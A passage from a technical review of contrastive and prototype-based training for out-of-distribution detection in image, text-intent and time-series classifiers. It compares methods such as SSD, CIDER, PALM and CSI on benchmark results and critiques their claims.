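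$$\text{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{k\in \mathcal{C}_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

A high CLP means that even classifiers trained on the outliers' own classes confuse them with familiar ones. Measured against CIFAR-10, the CLP of CIFAR-100 classes ranges from −7.4, where the classifiers give CIFAR-10 classes 0.06% of the probability, to −0.8, where they give them 45%. CIFAR-100 therefore mixes near outliers, such as leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, with distant ones, such as oranges, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10, although benchmarks usually treat the dataset as near-OOD. Among images with a CLP of −5 or more, the full method beat the baseline by 18 AUROC points, a larger gain than on more distant images.

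CLP requires labelled outliers, so it is useful for grading benchmarks but not for helping a detector in use. Its value also depends on how it is calculated. Winkens and colleagues call CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 the near pair and CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 a mix of near and far, while Keshtmand and colleagues reverse these labels, using a cut-off they chose by hand. The two papers probably disagree because Keshtmand and colleagues calculated a separate value for each familiar class instead of adding up the probabilities. This spreads the same confusion over a hundred classes, which makes outliers look farther from CIFAR-100.

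### Detection without labels

Sehwag and colleagues tested the argument without class labels, using a detector called SSD. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR for 500 epochs, fitted a single Gaussian to the features of the whole training set, and scored test images by Mahalanobis distance. The choice of distance mattered because the directions in which CIFAR-10 features vary most were the least useful for spotting CIFAR-100 images, and Euclidean distance gives those directions the most weight.

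SSD trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 99.6% against images of house numbers and 90.6% against CIFAR-100. When trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 94.9% against house numbers but only 69.6% against CIFAR-10.

The paper compares these features with those of a supervised network trained with the same budget and evaluated with the same kind of score. Of the 23 pairs of datasets in its table, SSD did better on 15, tied on 3 and did worse on 5. It did better in all six comparisons on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, often by a large margin (88.3% against 64.9% on scenes). Adding 10,000 unlabelled images raised SSD's AUROC on STL-10 against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%. This seems to be a practical advantage where labels are scarce.

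Elsewhere, the comparison makes SSD look better than it should. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, SSD gets 69.6% and the supervised network gets 55.3% with the Mahalanobis score, but the paper also lists 78.0% for MSP. On ImageNet-O, a set of outliers chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, SSD scored 45.2%, worse than guessing, compared with 75.5% for supervised features.

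In a further experiment, Sehwag and colleagues kept the SSD features but gave the detector five example images from each outlier class. The new score subtracts an image's distance to the outliers from its distance to the familiar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC rose from 69.6% to 78.3%, and it reached 89.4% with 1,000 outlier images. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to separate the two datasets, but the outliers didn't lie far enough from the familiar images for a detector to find them without examples.

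Keshtmand and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about MoCo. With a Mahalanobis score and CIFAR-10 as the training set, MoCo detected house numbers better than cross-entropy did (90.8% versus 89.1%) but CIFAR-100 images worse (78.4% versus 87.5%). They argue this is because MoCo barely separates the classes. They approximated each class and the whole dataset by Gaussians and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ. On CIFAR-10, the total was 44 for MoCo and 194 for SupCon. If the features mostly describe what familiar images have in common, near outliers will often have the same features.

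Keshtmand and colleagues go too far in concluding that such training is ineffective for near-OOD detection. SSD also trains without labels, and its 90.6% on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 equalled the supervised network's result. Keshtmand and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with batches of 256, whereas Sehwag and colleagues used 500 epochs and batches of 512, and found that both settings affect detection most when the outliers come from CIFAR-100. The two studies also used different temperatures and detection scores.

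Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, group SimCLR features by linking each image to its seven nearest neighbours, then measure the Mahalanobis distance to the closest group. They expect the grouping to help with near outliers, but their comparison with earlier detectors uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the outliers. They report 99.9% on this pair, but SSD had already reached 99.6%, which left almost no room for improvement.

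### Supervised contrastive training against cross-entropy

When labels are available, the contrastive loss can use them, and Sehwag and colleagues call this version SSD+. Their printed loss puts the sum over positives inside the logarithm, which gave Khosla and colleagues much lower ImageNet accuracy than putting it outside. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024) prints the same form under the name SupCon. SSD+ did very well on far outliers, reaching 98.2% on CIFAR-100 → SVHN, compared with 78.9% for MSP on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score gave only 72.1%. Sehwag and colleagues' headline figure of 78.3% for that pair comes from training a small classifier on the features and using its softmax probabilities, compared with 78.0% for MSP on an ordinary network.

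Sun and colleagues report larger gains with a nearest-neighbour detector. They ran it on cross-entropy features and on SupCon features, and call the SupCon version KNN+. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, SupCon cut the average FPR95 over five outlier sets from 29.2% to 11.1%, and the FPR95 on house numbers from 28.0% to 2.4%. On ImageNet, the average over four sets fell from 54.7% to 38.5%, although the FPR95 on textures rose from 10.9% to 15.6%.

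Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from longer training, since the SupCon network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100. All five outlier sets are far-OOD, and when Sun and colleagues tested harder outliers, they compared KNN+ only with SSD+, so that experiment doesn't show how much SupCon helped. KNN+ still accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10.

A poor choice of score can cancel the benefit of the contrastive loss. On the same SupCon network for ImageNet, replacing nearest neighbours with SSD+'s Mahalanobis score raised the average FPR95 from 38.5% to 63.2%, which is worse than nearest neighbours on the ordinary cross-entropy network. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that each of the thousand classes follows a Gaussian distribution. But Sehwag and colleagues recommend fitting a single Gaussian to the whole training set, which they found worked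 better than fitting one per class, so the comparison may not show SSD+ at its best.

Tack and colleagues instead keep the score fixed. Besides testing their own method, CSI, they compare cross-entropy training with plain supervised contrastive training. They score both with MSP, after fitting a linear classifier to the contrastive features. For models trained on CIFAR-10, contrastive training raised AUROC from 88.6% to 97.3% against house numbers, but only from 85.8% to 88.6% against CIFAR-100. Against blends of two CIFAR-10 images, AUROC barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.7%.

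Their second training set is ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. AUROC rose on three of the eight outlier sets and fell on the other five:

| Outliers for ImageNet-30 | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Dogs | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| Pets | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| Flowers | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Food | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
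| Textures | 90.1 | 92.1 |

Average detection performance barely changed, at about 90% for both, even though accuracy on the known classes rose from 94.3% to 96.9%. These ImageNet-30 figures come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. MSP also doesn't use distances between embeddings, which is where SupCon's compact classes should help most.

Keshtmand and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of training, because all their networks had the same architecture, number of epochs, batch size and augmentations. They averaged eight repeats and used two scores. One estimates the density of the training features without using labels, and the other is a Mahalanobis score with a covariance matrix for each class. AUROC on the colour datasets was:

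| Pair | Cross-entropy, density | SupCon, density | Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | SupCon, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 95.0 | 96.2 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 85.3 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 74.6 |

SupCon beat cross-entropy on 14 of the study's 16 pairs, which include handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, when outliers were detected with the Mahalanobis score, but on only 5 with the density score. A paper that reported only one score could therefore have favoured either loss, depending on the score it chose. When each loss is used with its better score, SupCon leads by one to two points on three of the four colour pairs and trails by three points on CIFAR-100 → SVHN.

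These results probably understate SupCon's performance, since it usually benefits from larger batches and longer training. SSD+ had both and got 98.2% on the pair where SupCon trails here. Still, equal training budgets remove most of the advantage KNN+ showed on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the training schedule accounts for a good part of that advantage.

A SupCon network has no classification layer, which makes it awkward to compare with other networks across many scores. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses OpenOOD's software to train networks with and without this layer, and omits every logit-based score for the SupCon network. In a narrower setting, *Beyond Deepfake vs Real* (2025) tests whether a detector of manipulated faces can recognise kinds of image absent from its training. SupCon outperformed both SimCLR and cross-entropy, whose features gave AUROCs between 56% and 68%.

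### Unknown intents in text

Chatbots that carry out tasks have the same problem. A bank's chatbot might sort messages into intents such as "check balance" or "report a lost card", and it should detect when a customer wants something else. In *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) argue that cross-entropy is inadequate because it only rewards correct classification and doesn't explicitly keep the intents apart, so they train with a supervised contrastive loss and treat each intent as a class.

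Text needs another way of producing two views because sentences can't be cropped or recoloured like images. Zeng and colleagues make small adversarial changes to a message's internal representation, aiming to make the training task harder. They report that this improves detection of unknown intents on two public datasets.

Other papers use similar training for text encoders. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) adds a contrastive term to the cross-entropy loss when fine-tuning a language model. *One Stone, Four Birds* (2024) uses supervised contrastive training in a question-answering system that must also handle unknown intents.

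These papers argue for contrastive training mainly because it widens the gaps between known classes, not because it produces richer features. That makes sense for a pretrained language model, which already represents a great deal about a sentence besides its intent. Fine-tuning on a few dozen intents can add little to this, but it can rearrange the features so that messages with the same intent lie close together. As with street signs, it is uncertain whether an unfamiliar request will then fall into one of the gaps.

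## Class prototypes and the angles between them

SupCon leaves gaps between its classes, and outliers can fall into them. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with SupCon, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle of only 29.86 degrees between ID and OOD embeddings. They considered this too small for reliable detection and designed a training method, CIDER (compactness and dispersion regularised learning), to increase the angle.

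The 29.86 degrees is the difference between two averages, not the angle between a familiar image and an outlier. Ming and colleagues measured how close each image was to its nearest class prototype, then averaged the results separately for familiar test images and outliers. Familiar images lay about 22 degrees from their own prototype, so the outliers lay roughly 52 degrees from the nearest one. The gap varied between outlier sets, from 23.9 degrees for CIFAR-100 images to 37.7 for house numbers.

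### How CIDER works

CIDER gives each class one prototype $\mu_c$ and models the class as a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian cloud for vectors of length one. The density of an embedding $z$ in class $c$ is

$$p(z \mid c) = Z(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c^\top z}$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class clusters around its prototype, and $Z(\kappa)$ makes the total probability one. At $\kappa = 0$, the class is spread evenly over the sphere.

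If all classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$, then $Z(\kappa)$ cancels, and the probability that $z$ belongs to class $c$ is a softmax over cosines with temperature $\tau = 1/\kappa$. CIDER's compactness loss is the cross-entropy of that softmax, where $c(i)$ is the class of training image $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top \mu_{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau}}$$

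This loss has the same form as the SimCLR loss, with class prototypes in place of other images. It compares each image only with the $C$ prototypes, so it depends less on a large batch than SupCon does.

CIDER uses $\tau = 0.1$, which Ming and colleagues took from SSD+, and their ablation found that small temperatures work better. Suppose a training photograph of a clock has cosine 0.55 with the clock prototype and 0.1 with the other nine. Its loss is 0.095, compared with 2.30 for a random guess among ten classes. Raising its cosine with the clock prototype to 0.95 would only lower the loss to 0.002. An image can therefore be easy to classify while still far from its prototype.

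The second loss pushes the prototypes apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c} e^{\mu_c^\top \mu_k/\tau}\Big)$$

The exponential concentrates the push on the closest pairs. If the clock prototype has cosine 0.5 with "cup" and 0.1 with "chair", the cup receives 98% of the push. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$, where the factor of 2 makes the two terms similar in size at the start of training.

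Recomputing every class average after each training step would be slow, so CIDER keeps a moving average. Whenever an embedding $z$ of class $c$ appears in a batch, the update is

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z}{\lVert \alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z \rVert}$$

Ming and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.95$ for CIFAR-10 and found 0.5 best for CIFAR-100. The prototypes are not trainable parameters, but CIDER updates them with the current batch's embeddings before computing its losses, so the dispersion loss can still change the encoder through those embeddings. When the team instead trained the prototypes by gradient descent, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about five points higher and varied more between runs. OPSupCon, the method of Seifi and colleagues, also trains its prototypes by gradient descent.

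At test time CIDER ignores the prototypes. It uses the nearest-neighbour score, with the 100th neighbour for CIFAR-10 and the 300th for CIFAR-100.

### Whether spreading the classes helps

The case for dispersion depends on outliers landing between familiar classes. Ming and colleagues give the example of a fox, which resembles both a cat and a dog. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. Increasing the separation to 90 degrees puts the fox 45 degrees from each, which makes it easier to reject. But if the network places foxes among the cats, moving the dog prototype away doesn't make them easier to reject.

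Their measurements on CIFAR-10, in degrees, fit the argument at first sight:

| Training loss | Between class prototypes | From an image to its own prototype | Gap between ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| SupCon | 75.5 | 22.1 | 29.9 |
| CIDER | 87.5 | 21.4 | 42.5 |

CIDER hardly makes the classes tighter than SupCon does. It mainly moves them 12 degrees farther apart, and the gap between ID and OOD grows by 13 degrees.

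Unlike the fox, the typical outlier seems to lie between many classes at once. If ten prototypes are all 75.5 degrees from one another, the point equally far from all of them is 55 degrees from each. If they are 87.5 degrees apart, it is 68 degrees from each. The outliers' distance from their nearest prototype rose similarly, from about 52 to about 64 degrees. For a point halfway between just two prototypes, the distance would have risen only from 38 to 44 degrees.

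However, dispersion cannot be the whole explanation. The prototypes are only 8 degrees farther apart with SupCon than with cross-entropy, yet the gap is 18 degrees larger.

A larger average gap also doesn't guarantee better detection. SupCon already worked well on CIFAR-10, where Ming and colleagues took these measurements. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) lists an average FPR95 of 13.7% for SupCon with the nearest-neighbour score (KNN+) and 13.0% for CIDER. FPR95 depends on the outliers closest to the familiar classes, and these can stay close even if outliers move away on average.

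The most direct test is to remove the dispersion loss. Ming and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 and reported AUROC:

| Outliers | Compactness loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.3 | 95.2 |
| LSUN | 85.8 | 96.3 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| iSUN | 84.5 | 83.0 |
| Places365 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Average | 85.7 | 87.7 |

They conclude that dispersion is key to OOD detection, but the table only weakly supports this. The average gain of two points depends on LSUN, and over the other four sets the average falls slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%. On Places365, spreading the classes lowers the score by six points. CIFAR-100 includes several kinds of landscape, so perhaps scenes from Places365 resemble particular classes and land near one of them instead of between several.

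### CIDER's results on CIFAR-100

CIDER's main comparison uses a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-100. SSD+ and KNN+ both train with SupCon. The figures are FPR95:

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 31.19 | 77.74 | 79.39 | 80.85 | 66.63 | 67.16 |
| KNN+ | 39.23 | 80.74 | 48.99 | 74.99 | 57.15 | 60.22 |
| CIDER | 23.09 | 79.63 | 16.16 | 71.68 | 43.87 | 46.89 |

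CIDER's average is 13.33 points better than KNN+'s, and about half of that improvement comes from LSUN. An earlier version of the paper gave the improvement as 19.36 points. On Places365, CIDER accepts four in five outliers, and its AUROC of 73.4% is below KNN+'s 77.6% and SSD+'s 79.9%. Averaged over all five sets, CIDER's AUROC is only 1.5 points higher than KNN+'s.

CIDER's average improvement was consistent across three runs, with a mean FPR95 of 46.5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, although iSUN alone varied by 8.5 points. The improvement also held when the Mahalanobis score replaced the nearest-neighbour score, with CIDER reaching 44.4% compared with 67.2% for SupCon.

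### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype may suit some classes poorly. For example, one prototype for clocks has to represent both wall clocks and digital alarm clocks, which look different. Lu and colleagues found that, in a CIDER network trained on CIFAR-100, some familiar images had a cosine of nearly zero to even the closest prototype. A detector can easily mistake such images for outliers, and accepting them requires lowering the threshold, which also admits more real outliers.

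PALM (prototypical learning with a mixture of prototypes) gives each class six prototypes. Each training image receives a set of weights over its own class's prototypes, with more weight on the closer ones. Without further adjustment, every image in a class could end up with most of its weight on the same prototype. PALM therefore adjusts the weights with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the weight table until all six prototypes get an equal share of the class's images. PALM then drops each image's smallest weight.

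If $w_{i,k}^{c}$ is the weight of image $i$ on prototype $k$ of class $c$, that image's loss becomes

$$\ell_i^{\text{PALM}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{k} w_{i,k}^{c(i)}\, e^{z_i^\top \mu_k^{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{c}\sum_{k} w_{i,k}^{c}\, e^{z_i^\top \mu_k^{c}/\tau}}$$

With one prototype per class and all weights equal to one, this reduces to one image's term in CIDER's compactness loss. Moving the embedding of a digital clock image toward the prototype it already resembles can now lower its loss. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Moving averages update the prototypes, as in CIDER, but much more slowly ($\alpha = 0.999$).

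With the Mahalanobis score, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.0% on the same CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 40.9% for CIDER in Lu and colleagues' table. Ming and colleagues had published a CIDER result six points worse than that, so PALM's advantage does not come from a weak baseline. The 28.0% was somewhat lucky, since PALM's mean over three runs was 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Unlike CIDER, PALM also improved on Places365, where its FPR95 was 64.7%.

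Without the loss between prototypes, PALM's FPR95 was 33.8%, still well below CIDER's, so most of the improvement does not require explicitly pushing prototypes apart. On CIFAR-10, however, PALM's average FPR95 was 15.0%, two points worse than CIDER's. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning with PALM gave an FPR95 of 33.2%, compared with 37.5% for CIDER and 32.4% for SSD+.

PALM can also train without labels. In this version, all the images share one pool of prototypes, and each altered view's weights are the target for the other view. On unlabelled CIFAR-100, this gave an average FPR95 of 43.4%, compared with 53.6% for CSI.

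### Prototypes fixed before training

CIDER's prototypes move throughout training, so nothing guarantees that they end up as far apart as possible. Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, settle the positions first. Their method, DHE, starts from the class averages of an untrained network and moves them until every pair of the $C$ prototypes has the same cosine:

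$$\mu_i^\top \mu_j = -\frac{1}{C-1}, \qquad i \neq j$$

For ten classes, this puts any two prototypes 96.4 degrees apart, compared with CIDER's average of 87.5 degrees on CIFAR-10. The prototypes then stay fixed while the encoder learns to place each image near the prototype for its class, using a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss.

One of DHE's two theoretical results is a theorem that, for a distance-based score, the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. Both distances involve only familiar images, so the theorem can hold only under some assumption about where outliers lie.

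The other theorem states that the sum of squared distances between prototypes is largest exactly when all the cosines equal $-1/(C-1)$. This is wrong, because any arrangement in which the prototypes add up to zero reaches the maximum, not only equal spacing. For example, four prototypes placed two at each end of a diameter reach it, even though two pairs of classes then coincide. The error doesn't harm the method, because DHE's loss directly encourages equal spacing by penalising each pair's departure from the target cosine.

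On CIFAR-100, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.5%, compared with 48.9% for CIDER in the same study. AUROC differed by only 0.4 points. There may be little room for improvement with this many classes, because 100 equally spaced prototypes are 90.6 degrees apart, and random directions in 128 dimensions already average about 90 degrees apart. At most 129 prototypes can be equally spaced in 128 dimensions, so equal spacing for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need a wider projection head.

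Zou and colleagues also report that DHE takes 62% less time to train than CIDER and about the same time as SupCon. The size of this saving probably depends on the implementation. CIDER takes 2.6 times as long as SupCon per pass through the data in Zou and colleagues' timings, but only 1.2 times as long in Lu and colleagues' timings.

### Numbers of prototypes that adapt to each class

PALM gives a class such as apples as many prototypes as a more varied class. Two papers from early 2026, by overlapping teams, let the number vary by class.

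Peng, Zhou and colleagues (February 2026) introduce a method called APEX in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They first looked for faults in a PALM network they had trained. Of its 600 prototypes, 55 nearly coincided with a prototype of another class. The two classes were typically similar, such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip.

APEX chooses the number of prototypes before training. It passes the images of each class through DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model, and fits mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of components $k$ to the resulting features. It then picks the $k$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

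$$\text{BIC}(k) = N(k)\ln n_c - 2\ln \hat{L}_c(k)$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, $N(k)$ the number of parameters in the mixture and $\hat{L}_c(k)$ the likelihood of the features under the best fit. Each extra component improves the fit but adds a penalty for its parameters. Training then follows PALM. At test time, APEX shrinks the Mahalanobis distance to classes whose prototypes are close to their own images and far from other classes.

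APEX's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 29.3%, compared with 33.4% for the PALM network trained for the APEX paper and 28.0% in PALM's own paper. The adaptive numbers alone gave 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Shuffling these numbers among the classes gave 30.8%. This small difference gives little reason to think that each class needs its own particular number. By the APEX paper's criterion, prototypes from different classes no longer coincided, but the closest pair still had a cosine of 0.987.

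The March paper, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, changes the numbers during training. Its method, PID, builds on PALM and adds two phases:

1. From epoch 200 to 250, PID looks for prototypes whose images are too scattered. If their variance is more than twice the class's average, it splits the prototype in two along the direction in which the images vary most.
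2. From epoch 250 to 300, PID divides each prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class by its distance to the nearest one of its own class. It deletes the prototype if the ratio is below 2.5.

On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class. PID's average FPR95 was 25.3%, the lowest of any method in this section, and varied little between runs. Because so few prototypes remained at the end, the benefit can't come simply from describing each class in more detail.

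The result also depends heavily on the variance threshold at which PID splits prototypes. FPR95 rises to 36.7% if the threshold is 1.9 times the average variance instead of 2.0, and to 38.6% if it is 2.1 times. PID did not beat the PALM network's 33.41% at any of the five other values the team tried. The improvement at 2.0 may therefore be specific to these test outliers, so PID needs a test on new outlier sets with the threshold fixed in advance.

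### What happens to near outliers

The averages so far cover mostly far-OOD sets. When the outliers are CIFAR-10 images, which are much closer to CIFAR-100, the ranking reverses:

| Method, trained on CIFAR-100 | Average FPR95, five outlier sets above | AUROC, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| KNN+ | 60.2 | 75.9 |
| CIDER | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| PALM | 28.0 | 72.3 |
| PID | 25.3 | 67.7 |

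The PID figures come from the PID paper, and the others come from Lu and colleagues. Each method that does better on the five sets does worse on CIFAR-10. This pattern fits the concern that compact classes lose details a detector needs, such as those that distinguish CIFAR-100's pickup trucks from the unfamiliar trucks in CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 may be an extreme case. PALM beat CIDER on the three other sets that Lu and colleagues count as near-OOD. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, PALM reached an AUROC of 76.9%, compared with 73.1% for CIDER, but plain MSP reached 80.3%. On the benchmark's far-OOD sets, PALM reached 93.0%, compared with 77.8% for MSP.

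### Time series

Prototypes can also help with recordings from sensors, such as heartbeats or body movements. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one encoder on the signal as it changes over time and another on the strength of each frequency in it. Both encoders place their embeddings on the same sphere, around the same learned prototypes, and each has its own vMF loss, like the one CIDER uses for compactness. A further loss term, one minus the cosine between a recording's two embeddings, keeps the encoders consistent.

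The team tested this method, HyperTF, on 158 public datasets, using each in turn as the familiar data and the rest as outliers. Datasets from the same kind of sensor counted as near-OOD. HyperTF used a Mahalanobis score computed after scaling the features to length one, and the team gave SSD+ the same score. Average FPR95 on near-OOD data was:

| Method | Single-channel recordings | Multi-channel recordings |
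|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| SSD+ | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| CIDER | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| HyperTF | 12.9 | 6.1 |

HyperTF has a clear advantage only on multi-channel recordings, where training with auxiliary outliers further lowered its FPR95 to 4.9%. CIDER did worse than both SupCon methods, the opposite of its result on CIFAR-100.

An ablation on the multi-channel data tested the effects of the sphere and of dispersion separately. Replacing ordinary logits with cosines to learned prototypes cut near-OOD FPR95 from 20.7% to 11.6% under the nearest-neighbour score. Adding CIDER's dispersion loss to a later version of the model raised near-OOD FPR95 from 10.2% to 12.5% and barely changed far-OOD detection, so Lunardi and colleagues left that loss out. The loss may have failed to help because HyperTF's prototypes are trainable, so the classification loss can already push them apart directly, whereas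 CIDER's prototypes move only as the images' embeddings move.

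## Augmentations: which altered images should attract and which should repel

Prototype methods rearrange the known classes, but they still train the encoder only on familiar images. Altered copies of the training photographs can partly make up for the missing outliers. In SimCLR, two altered views of a photograph attract each other. But some alterations are so drastic that the result no longer looks like a training photograph, so it can stand in for an outlier during training.

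Making altered views attract has the opposite effect to making them repel. Suppose one view of a cup is red and the other is blue. If the views attract, the loss falls as their embeddings become more similar, so the encoder learns to discard colour. If they repel, the loss falls as their embeddings become less similar, so the encoder has to represent colour. The same applies to orientation, sharpness or the arrangement of an object's parts.

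Rotated copies of an image work poorly as positives, and standard contrastive training leaves them out. Tack and colleagues instead use them as negatives in their method, CSI (contrasting shifted instances), and call an alteration used this way a shifting transformation.

### How CSI trains on rotated images

1. Make four copies of each photograph, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.
2. Treat each copy as a separate image, and make two views of it with the usual random crops, flips and colour changes.
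3. Apply the SimCLR loss to all the views together.
4. Train an extra linear layer to predict how far each view has been turned, and add its cross-entropy to the loss.

If $\mathcal{B}_S$ is the batch after transformation $S$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\Big(\bigcup_{S}\mathcal{B}_S\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the loss for predicting the rotation. With a blue cup, a white cup and a clock, there are 12 rotated images and 24 views. An upright view of the blue cup has one positive, which is the other upright view of the same cup. Of its 22 negatives, six show the blue cup at other angles and 16 show the white cup or the clock.

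The contrastive part of the loss only requires the model to represent an upside-down cup differently from the same cup upright. The other part, predicting the angle, requires features of "upside down" that hold for both cups and clocks.

### Choosing what to repel

To choose a transformation, Tack and colleagues first train plain SimCLR and measure its AUROC in separating altered images from the originals. They call this score the transformation's "OOD-ness". Computing it requires no real outliers.

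They tested the rule on one-class CIFAR-10, where a network trains on a single class, such as cats, and the other nine classes are the outliers. Plain SimCLR has an average AUROC of 87.9% over the ten choices of training class.

| Alteration | OOD-ness | AUROC when copies attract | AUROC when copies repel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
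| Blanking out a patch | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Using rotated images as positives lowers AUROC by 11 points, while using them as negatives raises it by 6. The rule correctly identifies rotation and shuffling as the best negatives, but it doesn't correctly rank the other four augmentations. For example, adding noise works better than blanking out a patch, although SimCLR detects noisy images less easily.

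High OOD-ness can't be enough either. Pure static would be very easy to detect, but repelling it would probably teach an encoder little about cats. Tack and colleagues therefore also want the altered images to remain meaningful, which their OOD-ness measure doesn't capture. They still list the choice of what to contrast as an open question.

The usual positives matter even more. Without random cropping, AUROC drops from 87.9% to 55.7%, barely above chance. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) suggests a reason. SimCLR never treats two different cups as positives, but close crops of their handles can look almost identical, and these overlaps indirectly pull the cups' representations together. The theory is about performance on later tasks such as classification, but a detector also benefits if familiar images lie close together.

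Removing colour jitter lowers AUROC to 78.8%, and removing random conversion to greyscale lowers it to 78.4%. Detection gets worse even though these alterations teach the encoder to ignore colours that might identify an outlier, possibly because two crops of the same photograph usually share colours, which would let the encoder match them without learning about shapes. Using greyscale copies as negatives instead brings AUROC back to 88.3%, so the encoder can learn to distinguish colour images from greyscale ones without any loss in detection.

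### CSI's detection score

CSI's basic score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the embedding before scaling:

$$S_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \cos\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big)\,\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The $x_m$ are the training images. If a familiar cup has a cosine of 0.9 and a length of 20, it scores 18. A street sign with a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 12 scores 9.6, so the scores differ by much more than the cosines do.

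Surprisingly, an embedding's length carries information even though the contrastive loss depends only on its direction. Geometry may explain part of this. Changing the length doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes it slightly longer. Many such steps could lengthen the embeddings of training images and similar images. Consistent with this, Tack and colleagues found that length separates familiar images from outliers better as training continues.

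The full score rotates the test image by each of the four angles, compares each copy with training images rotated by the same angle, and adds the rotation classifier's logits for the correct angles. Length alone scores higher than nearest cosine alone on both one-class CIFAR-10 (92.7% against 90.1%) and one-class ImageNet-30 (88.6% against 83.2%). On CIFAR-10, their product reaches 93.3% and the full score reaches 94.3%.

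Removing the length of feature vectors helped the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, but that detector uses Euclidean distance, which makes familiar images look less familiar because their vectors tend to be longer. CSI multiplies cosine similarity by length, so the extra length raises the familiarity score of these images.

### Where the gain comes from

Repelling rotated copies raises AUROC from SimCLR's 87.9% to 91.6%, and adding rotation prediction raises it to 94.3%. Rotation prediction without a contrastive loss gives only 88.6%. Each result uses a score designed for its own training loss, so the differences between them reflect both training and scoring.

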